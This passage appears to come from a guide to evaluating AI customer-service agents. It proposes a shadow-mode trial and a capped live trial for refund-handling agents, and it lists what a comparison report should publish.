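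The shop can start by letting both agents propose actions on real requests while its staff decide what to do. This reveals wrong proposals without harming customers, but nobody answers the agents' questions at this stage, so B also needs a small live trial with a limit on the size of refunds. The rate of rare errors will remain uncertain, because an agent that makes no wrong refunds in 200 tasks could still make them in up to 1.5% of requests, or 150 in every 10,000.

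### What to publish

A report that compares two agents should give:

- the model versions, prompts, harness, tools, turn cap and simulated user;
- the primary measure, and when the evaluators chose it;
- the number of tasks, the number of runs per task and the unit of resampling;
- success, wrong actions, declines and cut-off episodes for each scenario type, including complete tasks;
- turns per success, tool calls by outcome, questions on complete and incomplete tasks, and calibration for each condition;
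- the paired difference on each measure with its 95% interval, and the share of tasks on which the agents disagree;
- the judge's error rates for each agent, with the number of human labels behind them;
- the costs behind any composite score, and the cost of a wrong action at which the ranking changes;
- the logs, so that others can score the episodes again under different rules.
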